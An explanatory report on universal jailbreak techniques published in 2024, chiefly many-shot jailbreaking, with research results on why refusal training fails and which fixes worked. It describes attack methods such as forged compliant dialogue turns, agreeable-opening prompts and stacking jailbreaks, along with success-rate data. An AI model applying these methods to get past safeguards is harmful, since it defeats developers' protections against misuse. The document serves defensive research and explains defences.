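# Universal jailbreak techniques disclosed in 2024 and how developers responded

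## What a universal jailbreak is and what it means to close one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an AI chat model produce something its developer trained it to refuse or built filters to block. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests with little or no change, so one person can find it and thousands can reuse it. Several became public between April and December 2024. Some came from Anthropic and Microsoft, which build or sell such models, and others from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and a hobbyist who posts as Pliny the Prompter. Developers responded with new training, new filters and changes to their products. It is harder to tell whether those responses removed a weakness or only blocked the published example of it, and judging that requires some understanding of how refusal works.

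### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using a very large body of writing (pretraining). They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and teach it to refuse harmful requests. This last step, safety training, uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which people or other AI models rate sample answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Safety training does not reliably delete what the model learned in pretraining, so much of its knowledge about subjects such as poisons or malware remains. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as attempts to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

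Whoever runs the product, known as the operator, can add a system message with standing instructions that the model should rank above anything the user types. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out such a ranking for the company's models, with some safety limits that neither operators nor users can override. But a model follows the ranking only as well as it has learned to. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that training can never cover every situation and may generalize in unintended ways.

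Filters sit outside the model and are usually classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block any they flag as harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, calls training the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It describes separate classifiers as standard for frontier models.

### Why refusal fails

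The usual account of the failures comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes and tested them by building attacks based on them. The researchers tried 30 methods, including controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test set was 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own safety testing. Studies like this usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or requests in which the model complied, as judged by a person or another model. Here the researchers judged the responses by hand, and the rates are shares of requests.

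The first cause Wei and colleagues identify is *competing objectives*. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a jailbreak can set these goals against one another. Suppose a user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting. GPT-4 complied with 22% of requests with the agreeable opening and 6% with the greeting, close to the 3% for requests with no jailbreak.

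*Mismatched generalization* is the other cause. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests in a standard computer encoding of text. When both question and answer were encoded, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mainly because it could not read the encoding, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

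Attacks that combined several techniques worked best. One of them succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of the methods tested succeeded on each model.

The two causes need different fixes. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is in what training optimises. Fixing mismatched generalization requires safety training as broad as the model's abilities, which keep growing. Filters need the same breadth, because a classifier cannot block a request written in an encoding it cannot decode.

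The evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data or the models' internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the pair of explanations a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from mismatched generalization to test whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

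### Universal, single-use and transferable jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious prompt as an exploit *e* (the wording that defeats the refusal) joined to a payload *p* (the harmful request). A universal jailbreak is an *e* that keeps working as *p* changes.

A bookshop's AI assistant, for example, might have orders never to reveal how a novel ends. One customer learns the ending of a particular whodunit by asking whether the butler still has his job in the sequel. That jailbreak works only for that book. Another customer finds that the assistant gives away any ending if the question looks like part of a school quiz. This jailbreak is universal because only the title has to change. If it also works on a rival shop's assistant, built on another company's model, it transfers.

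A universal jailbreak does not necessarily transfer from one model to another. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. When a jailbreak does transfer, *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) takes it as a sign that the models share a weakness that isn't specific to one company's system. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that transfer also lets attackers develop a universal attack on a freely downloadable model and then use the same input against a commercial one.

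Tests differ in how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, requires a jailbreak to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and to yield highly detailed, specific information. It argues that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional vague success is of little use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse. For a bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get all five of its biological test questions answered from a clean chat, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The numbers of universal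 jailbreaks found in these programmes therefore cannot be compared with each other.

### Where a developer can act

A developer who learns of a jailbreak has six places to put a fix.

| Place | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known text | Exact and near copies of a published prompt | The same idea in other words |
| Input classifier | Prompts that show harmful intent or resemble earlier attacks | Prompts that look harmless, or that it cannot read |
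| System message | Simple attempts, by restating the limits to the model | Inputs that lead the model to disregard those instructions |
| Retraining | Kinds of attack that the new training examples cover | Kinds that the examples missed |
| Output classifier | Recognisably harmful answers, whatever prompt produced them | Disguised answers, or harm spread over innocent-looking ones |
| Account action | Further attempts by a user the developer has noticed | First attempts, and users who return unrecognised |

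Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest attacks. A developer can update a separate classifier far more often. Input and output classifiers also catch attacks that the other would miss. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the output classifier reassesses the answer as each new piece of text arrives and can stop it midway. The input classifier blocks, among other things, attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable to the output classifier.

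The usual drawback of a stricter safeguard is over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's moderation classifier screened both inputs and outputs, refusals rose significantly on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Developers can act against individual accounts, which lets them restrict some users without restricting everyone. Microsoft's policy is to deny its AI tools to the state-backed hacking groups and criminal syndicates it tracks. Under OpenAI's published policy, as reposted in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder measure, in which the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of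 requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Developers' customers control some of the filters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' controls, reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents provides a framework for checking inputs and outputs but leaves customers to set the rules. A fix in ChatGPT therefore may not reach every product built on the same model.

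### Three tests of "closed"

When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the claim can mean at least three things, and a separate test goes with each:

- **Published text.** The prompt that the discoverer published no longer works.
- **Rewording.** Paraphrases and altered copies of that prompt fail too.
- **New attacks.** Fresh attacks that exploit the same weakness, with nothing of the original wording, also fail.

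A text-level fix blocks the published wording and close copies of it, but may fail on everything else. A mechanism-level fix also stops new wordings that exploit the same weakness. Public demonstrations tend to check only the published text, which is the easiest check and the least informative, because a text-level fix may pass it. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from the internet to do poorly, because providers patch the ones in wide circulation. In their own testing, they therefore build a new prompt around the underlying mechanism.

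OpenAI now does something similar. For GPT-6 Astra, it retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and assembled a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacking model not used in training. It then added attackers that adjust their approach over several turns.

The new-attack test can never be finished, because a failed search shows only that the searcher found nothing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks around the preview release of GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after the full release. The test also depends on what counts as "the same weakness". Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, but other methods still got through on all 32 requests. The training had closed the weakness if it is defined as role play, at least against the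 attacks tried, but not if it is defined as competing objectives. For the 2024 techniques, the fairest definition is the mechanism that the discoverers identified, because that is what the developers were told about.

The result should also include over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would pass all three tests. Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless request when it came inside one of the role-play prompts.

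### Shared prompts before 2024

People began trading jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. Wei and colleagues attribute its success to competing objectives, because its dense role-play instructions conflicted with the model's safety training.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families. Most families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted about seven months. The original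 DAN family circulated from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and a more elaborate family derived from it, which added claims of special privileges, lasted 280 days. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only one, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days.

These durations show only how long people kept posting a prompt. To measure how long prompts kept working, Shen and colleagues ran prompts from the eleven largest families against three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They counted an attempt as successful if the response answered the forbidden question.

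| GPT-3.5 version | Average ASR (share of attempts) | ASR of the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The averages overstate what the prompts added, because the question set included subjects such as political lobbying that the model would mostly discuss anyway. With no jailbreak, the March version answered 41% of the questions. On illegal activity alone, the prompts raised the rate from 5% to 52%. Even so, publicly posted prompts worked about as well in June as in March, and then most stopped working.

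OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed by November. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question was placed inside a known jailbreak prompt, which suggests that the safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the request. The effect of rewording supports this interpretation. Random typing errors in a tenth of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up from 47.7% to 85.7%, and machine translation into Chinese and back brought it to 60%. By the tests above, OpenAI had largely blocked the published prompts but not reworded versions of them.

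Filters trained on old prompts also became less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In their main comparison, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts. Retraining worked because shared jailbreak prompts changed slowly and because the study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

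By early 2024, developers could manage a long, conspicuous prompt such as DAN once they had seen it. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft wrote, when introducing their own technique, that input filters can catch such prompts because they often contain recognisably malicious text. Some of the techniques published that year used prompts that contained much less for a filter to recognise.

### The disclosures of 2024

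- **2 April:** Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes filling a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, with invented examples of compliance.
- **April:** Microsoft researchers publish Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, meaning one spread over several messages, that moves from harmless questions towards a harmful goal.
- **May:** Pliny the Prompter releases GODMODE GPT, a customised ChatGPT with a jailbreak already built in.
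- **June:** Microsoft discloses Skeleton Key, which persuades a model to amend its safety rules instead of breaking them.
- **October:** Unit 42 publishes Deceptive Delight, which places a harmful topic among harmless ones in a single story.
- **December:** Unit 42 publishes Bad Likert Judge, which asks a model to rate harmful content on a scale and then to illustrate the ratings.

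## How many-shot jailbreaking works

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak in which the attacker writes a long series of invented exchanges where a user asks harmful questions and an AI assistant answers every one. The attacker puts the question they want answered at the end and sends the whole text to the model as a single input. The technique needs no role play, code or clever wording. A safety-trained model still refuses the final question after one or a handful of invented exchanges, but often answers it after a few hundred.

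Each invented exchange is a "shot", the usual term for a worked example placed in a model's input. Other researchers had already tried the idea with a few shots, and Anthropic's team tested it with hundreds. They generated the examples with an internal model trained to follow instructions but given no safety training.

### Long inputs and invented turns

The attack became practical because context windows grew. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, enough for several long novels. The longest prompts in Anthropic's tests had nearly 70,000 tokens, too many for a typical model at the start of 2023. Developers had lengthened the windows to make their products more useful, and Anthropic cited the attack as a warning that a seemingly harmless update can create a weakness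 nobody has checked for.

The plain form of the attack also required access to a model's API, the interface through which programmers send it text directly, because ordinary chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert forged assistant turns. A conversation reaches a chat model as one long text, with markers showing which parts come from the operator, the user and the assistant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains that training teaches the model to treat these parts differently. User text may contain anything, including harmful requests, while assistant text normally shows the model following its rules. A forged assistant turn therefore looks like a record of the model's own behaviour.

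Anthropic tested whether the attack depended on the labels that mark user and assistant turns by swapping them, translating them, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes altered the attack's initial effectiveness, but each added example helped about as much as before, and the altered versions seemed slightly more effective overall. When the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble those of the real labels over the first few exchanges, so the model was identifying the speakers from the text. Anthropic inferred that an attacker who had to use other labels could still succeed with a long enough prompt.

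### What the attack achieved

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, then a recent Anthropic model, and three kinds of test. The first consisted of harmful requests in four categories. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. The third combined harmless questions with examples in which the assistant insulted the user, to see whether the model would do the same.

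For the harmful requests, the judge was Claude 2.0 itself, which the researchers had prompted to distinguish refusals from potentially harmful answers. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. The rates below are shares of requests:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
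| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anthropic summed up the results by saying that the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The claim about 5 shots describes the harmful requests well, but insults were easier to obtain, and their rate passed 50% at around 8 shots. The claim about 256 shots is more accurate for the milder tests. Insults exceeded 90% at 256 shots, and the personality answers came close to 100%. Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests at 205 shots. Anthropic saw no plateau on the harmful requests up to nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rate for discriminatory content rose only slightly between 128 and 205 shots.

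To see whether the method worked on other companies' models, the researchers put the psychopathy questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0. About 128 shots were enough to make all five give the unwanted answers. The researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because the study needed probabilities that those models did not provide. The results are good evidence that the weakness was not specific to Anthropic, but an unwanted yes-or-no answer about personality is a much smaller failure than dangerous instructions. The test does not show how readily the other four models would have given such instructions.

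A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the 200 requests, as judged by GPT-4. In HarmBench's original tests of the model, the best earlier method reached 2%. Adding other known jailbreaks to the examples raised the rate to around 40%. Microsoft's researchers later used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for their own technique, Crescendo.

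### The power law

Success rates reveal little while an attack almost always fails. A jailbreak that improves from one success in a million attempts to one in ten thousand would score zero both times in a test of a few hundred requests. Anthropic therefore also measured how probable a model found a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer. As the number of shots grew, the results followed a simple formula:

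**negative log-probability = C n^(−α) + K**

- **Negative log-probability** is the logarithm of the answer's probability with the sign reversed, averaged over many questions. Lower values mean a more probable answer, and zero means certainty. With natural logarithms, a value of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a value of 1 is about 37%.
- **n** is the number of shots.
- **C** sets the starting height of the curve. It is larger when the model begins with strong resistance.
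- **α** (alpha) is the speed at which the model learns from the examples. The larger it is, the faster the resistance falls.
- **K** is the floor that the curve approaches however many shots the attacker adds.

This relationship is a power law. If K is zero, its plot is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and α is how steeply the line falls. Researchers can then test short prompts and estimate how long a prompt would have to be to succeed.

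The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose K = 0, α = 0.5 and C = 10, and the attack works once the negative log-probability falls to 1. The attacker then needs 10/√n to equal 1, which gives 100 shots. The last column assumes that each shot takes 250 tokens.

| Change | C | α | Shots needed | Length of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 25,000 tokens |
| Double C | 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 100,000 tokens |
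| Halve α | 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2,500,000 tokens |

Doubling C, the model's initial resistance, quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs, while halving α, its speed of learning, multiplies that number by a hundred and pushes the prompt beyond a million-token context window. Raising C therefore only delays the attack, since an attacker can overcome it with a longer context window or by adding a second jailbreak. A lasting fix has to bring α close to zero, so that extra examples stop helping, or raise K above the point at which the attack works. Most of the retraining that Anthropic tried raised only C.

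The threshold of 1 would make no sense for long answers, because a long answer can be worded in so many ways that even a fully jailbroken model gives any particular wording a tiny probability. Anthropic's values for the harmful requests were in the hundreds. For those requests, the law describes a trend, and the success rates measure how often the model complied.

Later studies have confirmed the trend but not the exact formula. Ackerman and Panickssery, who also co-wrote Anthropic's paper, found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely downloadable model from Meta. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the power law with three alternatives on seven Llama and Gemma models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, using harmful requests as well as ordinary reasoning and personality tests. All four fitted about equally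 well, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. Anthropic found that a modified power law, which levels off at very small numbers of shots, described some of its data better. Extrapolations far beyond the tested range are therefore less certain than the basic finding that more examples weaken refusal.

### Why examples can outweigh safety training

Anthropic attributes many-shot jailbreaking to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without retraining. For example, a user can list English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and get the French for it without asking for a translation. In the jailbreak, the examples show an assistant that answers every request, and the model can pick up that pattern in the same way.

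Anthropic had two main pieces of evidence that the jailbreak relies on a model's ability to learn from examples. First, the researchers gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 six sets of harmless questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. Its answers improved with the number of examples, following the same kind of power law as the jailbreak. Second, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally learned faster from examples, with a higher α, and so needed fewer shots to reach a given chance of success.

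Neither result is conclusive, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. The team also showed mathematically that a power law arises in a very simple model whose answer depends on an average over all the examples, because the random variation in an average shrinks as examples accumulate. But they left open whether real language models work that way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded how the models internally represented the same harmful question after different numbers of harmful examples. With one example, the representation was close to those of other questions the models recognised as harmful. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it was among those of harmless questions. Chen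 and colleagues argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data, which lasts only while the model is processing that input. Their derivation is an approximation that assumes each example has a small effect. They observed the shift in representation directly, though so far in only these two small models.

Arora and colleagues describe a model as starting with a prior, an initial estimate of what kind of text it is processing, and revising it after each example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training has set the odds of "this is an assistant that answers everything" at one in a million, and each example doubles those odds. Twenty examples would make them about even. If further training made the starting odds a thousand times lower, the attacker would need only ten more examples. Real models learn less neatly than this, but the arithmetic illustrates how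 training that makes a model much safer on short prompts may only modestly increase the number of examples an attacker needs.

This account fitted Llama 3.1 8B, which Arora and colleagues compared before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from examples, and with enough of them both versions treated it as the expected pattern. The researchers do not claim to have proved that language models reason this way, since formulas not based on this theory fitted just as well.

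If many-shot jailbreaking works through in-context learning, it is hard to prevent without harming legitimate uses, because customers depend on the same ability. They use examples to show a model how to sort complaints, follow a house style or fill in an unfamiliar form, and weakening learning from examples in general would damage all of these uses. Shortening the context window would stop the attack entirely, but customers would lose the long inputs they wanted. The remaining option is to teach the model to learn from every pattern except harmful ones, and in 2024 nobody had shown how to do that reliably.

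The attack also fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, because each added example makes the model more likely to continue the pattern instead of refusing.

### Evidence that length matters in itself

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view that the model is learning from the content of the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Input length affected success more than the number of examples did. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better, and even meaningless filler text could weaken refusal. Success rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length, whereas the power law would predict a steady climb.

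This does not necessarily refute Anthropic's account, because most of the inputs began with an instruction that told the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted, apart from some failures near the maximum length. Much of the study may therefore measure how a long input weakens resistance to the opening instruction, which is itself a different jailbreak. Anthropic also generated new examples, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets and suggest that unfamiliar examples may have more effect. When they tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet had instruction training, harmful examples made harmful answers more likely and harmless examples did not, as Anthropic's account predicts.

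Long inputs most likely expose two weaknesses. Models learn from harmful examples, and their safety training also becomes less reliable as the input grows, whatever the input contains. A filter that looks for harmful questions and answers might catch an attack that uses harmful examples, but it would find nothing to flag in long, harmless text.

### How far the method is universal

In Anthropic's main experiments, the examples and the final question came from the same set. A real attacker may not have such closely matched examples. Someone who wants to know how to make a biological weapon, for instance, is unlikely to have hundreds of correct answers on the subject already. The researchers therefore tested whether examples on some subjects would get a model to answer a harmful question on another.

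"Many-shot Jailbreaking" describes a test of which examples would lead a model to give deceptive answers. Examples that dealt only with discrimination failed, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. The model apparently learned to comply in general only when the examples covered a variety of subjects.

Deception was a favourable case, however. When the researchers repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, the attack was weaker for most categories if the examples left out the target's subject, though it still grew stronger with more shots. In the HarmBench tests, too, examples from the same category as the request helped, especially when there were few examples. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed topics, so the importance of variety is less certain than the original paper implies.

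Many-shot jailbreaking is universal as a method, because the same approach worked on many kinds of request and on models from several companies. Whether a single universal prompt exists, a fixed block of examples to which anyone can add any question, is less clear. Anthropic said only that a sufficiently long and varied prompt could potentially serve as one, and its main experiments drew a new set of examples for each question.

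The results would also fall short of some later definitions of a universal jailbreak. The best rate in Anthropic's table of harmful requests is 73%, just under FAR.AI's threshold of 75%. The judge checked only whether the model had refused, not whether its answer was as detailed and specific as Anthropic's 2025 standard requires.

### Why Anthropic published it

Before announcing many-shot jailbreaking publicly, Anthropic shared the details confidentially with academic researchers and other AI companies. It also met with many developers of large language models to discuss the findings, including what it had learned about possible fixes. By the time of the announcement, it had put some protections in place on its own systems.

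In its announcement, Anthropic gave four reasons for making the method public:

- The problem was hard to fix, and more researchers working on it might find a solution sooner.
- Anthropic wanted developers and researchers to make a habit of sharing such discoveries openly.
- The attack was simple and shorter versions were already in print, so with so much attention on long context windows somebody else would probably find it soon.
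- Current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, which made this the time to work on jailbreaks, before more capable models arrived.

The third reason is persuasive, since the method requires no special skill and extends an idea that was already public. The fourth was bound to stop applying as models improved. The research paper acknowledges that malicious users could easily adopt the technique, and says only that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed that risk. It argues partly that few organisations were using these models in defence, healthcare or critical infrastructure in 2024, but predicts that this would change quickly.

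## What developers tried against many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic tested several fixes before it published the attack. It judged them by their effect on the power law, looking for changes in C, the model's initial resistance, and above all in α, the speed at which examples weaken that resistance.

### Retraining the model

Anthropic found that ordinary safety training did not lower α, so doing more of it would not solve the problem. The researchers ran the attack at successive points during both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good sample answers, and reinforcement learning. Training made unwanted answers to short prompts less likely, which raised C, but each extra example still weakened the model's resistance as quickly as before.

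C rose sharply during reinforcement learning. This training can change how a model spreads probability among possible answers, which might make one particular harmful answer look rarer without making the model safer. To check whether this explained the rise, the researchers adjusted temperature, the setting that controls the spread. Even the best temperature lowered C only a little compared with the rise during training, so this effect was not the main explanation.

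The researchers then trained a model on examples of the attack. Each training prompt contained one to ten invented exchanges and ended with a harmless answer. The prompts covered all eight combinations of harmless and harmful example questions, example answers and final questions, so that the model would learn to respond harmlessly whatever came before. They trained the model on up to about a billion tokens, then tested it with up to 30 examples, three times the maximum used in training. C rose again, but α barely changed.

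After enough of the same training, adding more examples of good behaviour to a prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, because the model had already learned to give one by default. Harmful examples could still override that default.

Reinforcement learning on the attack produced much the same result. Anthropic took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Whenever the attack worked, the model that scores answers during training penalised the harmful response. C rose but α did not change, and varying the share of attack prompts up to half of the training mix made no real difference. None of the retraining noticeably raised K, the floor of the curve.

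A higher C only delays the attack, as the earlier worked example showed. If K is zero and the attack works once the negative log-probability falls to a threshold T, the number of examples an attacker needs is:

**n = (C / T)^(1/α)**

In that example, doubling C raised the number of sample dialogues needed for the jailbreak from 100 to 400. That would protect a model whose context window could hold only 200, and Anthropic accepted that such training might be enough for products with a fixed, limited window.

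Adding a second jailbreak can undo much of the delay. If it lowers C from 20 to 12 in the same case, the attack needs 144 examples instead of 400. Anthropic observed this kind of effect when it combined many-shot prompts with an instruction to begin by agreeing, the technique Wei and colleagues had used to demonstrate competing objectives. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, the combination worked better than the plain attack at every length tested. Adding a string of characters found by automated search greatly increased the chance of a harmful answer when there were no examples, but helped much less in long prompts.

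Anthropic concluded that none of this retraining was a long-term solution. It did not rule out that a different kind of training would do better, but it expected developers to find it hard to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

### Adding refusals or warnings to the prompt

Anthropic had more success when it changed the prompt before it reached the model. The researchers compared two methods on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks containing 8 to 205 examples.

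In-Context Defense uses examples in the prompt, as the attack does, but its examples show the model refusing. The researchers recorded Claude 2.0 refusing 20 other harmful questions and put these exchanges before the attack. Cautionary Warning Defense instead adds a paragraph before the input that warns the model the question may be a trick and tells it that it is free to refuse. A short reminder follows the input.

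| Defence | ASR with 205 examples (share of requests) |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals before the input | 54% |
| Warning text before and after the input | 2% |

The pattern was similar with shorter attacks. Anthropic thought more refusals might help, but considered it impractical to use a defence that had to grow with the attack.

The paper's main text places the questions behind these figures in the deception category, but an appendix describes them as a selection from all the categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because in Anthropic's main experiment, attacks with 205 examples succeeded on 73% of deception requests but averaged 59% over the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

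Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows* repeated the fall from 61% to 2% but left out the words "in one case" from Anthropic's announcement, so a reader could easily take 2% for the attack's success rate against a finished fix. The figure came from one experiment on one model, and Anthropic had not measured how the warnings affected ordinary use. A model that reads a warning with every prompt might refuse more harmless questions, for example. The paper left that trade-off to future work, and in April 2024 the company was still studying how such methods affected its models, including the new Claude 3 family.

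The 2% success rate comes from an experiment, not from the protections that Anthropic deployed. In its announcement, Anthropic said that it had deployed some mitigations and, separately, that its more successful methods involved classifying and modifying prompts. It did not say whether the deployed system used this warning or how many attacks still got through. In the experiment, the researchers added the warning to every prompt and used no classifier to pick out suspicious ones, so the deployed system may have worked quite differently. Anthropic also said it was watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection.

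The position of the added text may explain why the warning worked so much better than the refusals. Claude 2.0 read the 20 refusals first and then as many as 205 harmful exchanges, while part of the warning came at the end. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of position on Llama 3.1 8B, using a single example of a refused request. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Anthropic had also used. One refusal at the start reduced this to 58%, one in the middle to 42.5%, and one after the final question to 4.2%. Ten refusals at the start, their version of In-Context Defense, reduced the rate only to 55%, much as Anthropic had found.

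Chen and colleagues also measured the side effects of putting the refusal last. Llama's average score on seven tests of general and long-document ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. It refused 9.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, up from 9.0%. A retraining method called MUSE reduced the attack's success rate only to 25% and raised refusals on XSTest to 28%. The added refusal took about a twentieth of a second to process, and a company can use it without access to the model's internals.

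Their explanation for the effect is less convincing than the measurements. They argue that the added refusal moves the model's internal representation of the harmful question back towards those of questions it refuses. But models such as Llama process text in order, so words added after a question can affect what the model does next but not how it has already represented the question. The attacks in the study also predate the defence, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

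### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery reported using fine-tuning to reduce α, which Anthropic had been unable to do, as well as to raise the starting resistance. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and combined two measures.

One defence was input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes the standard markers for user and assistant turns from anything the user sends. An attacker then has to make up other labels for the invented exchanges. The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or, where the invented assistant had been insulting, a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the standard markers and half used made-up labels. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve the model's normal style and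 its ability to learn from harmless examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested the result with 100 attacks from each of four sources, two of which they had not used in training. Two AI judges decided whether each response was appropriate. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of requests, averaged over the two judges.

| Test set | Examples | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
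|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 48 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 48 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 28 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, source used in training | 48 | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Removing the markers stopped nearly all the harmful answers without retraining, but did not stop most of the insults. It may work less well on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attack partly because it could not interpret the unfamiliar labels. In Anthropic's tests, changing the labels had not slowed the attack.

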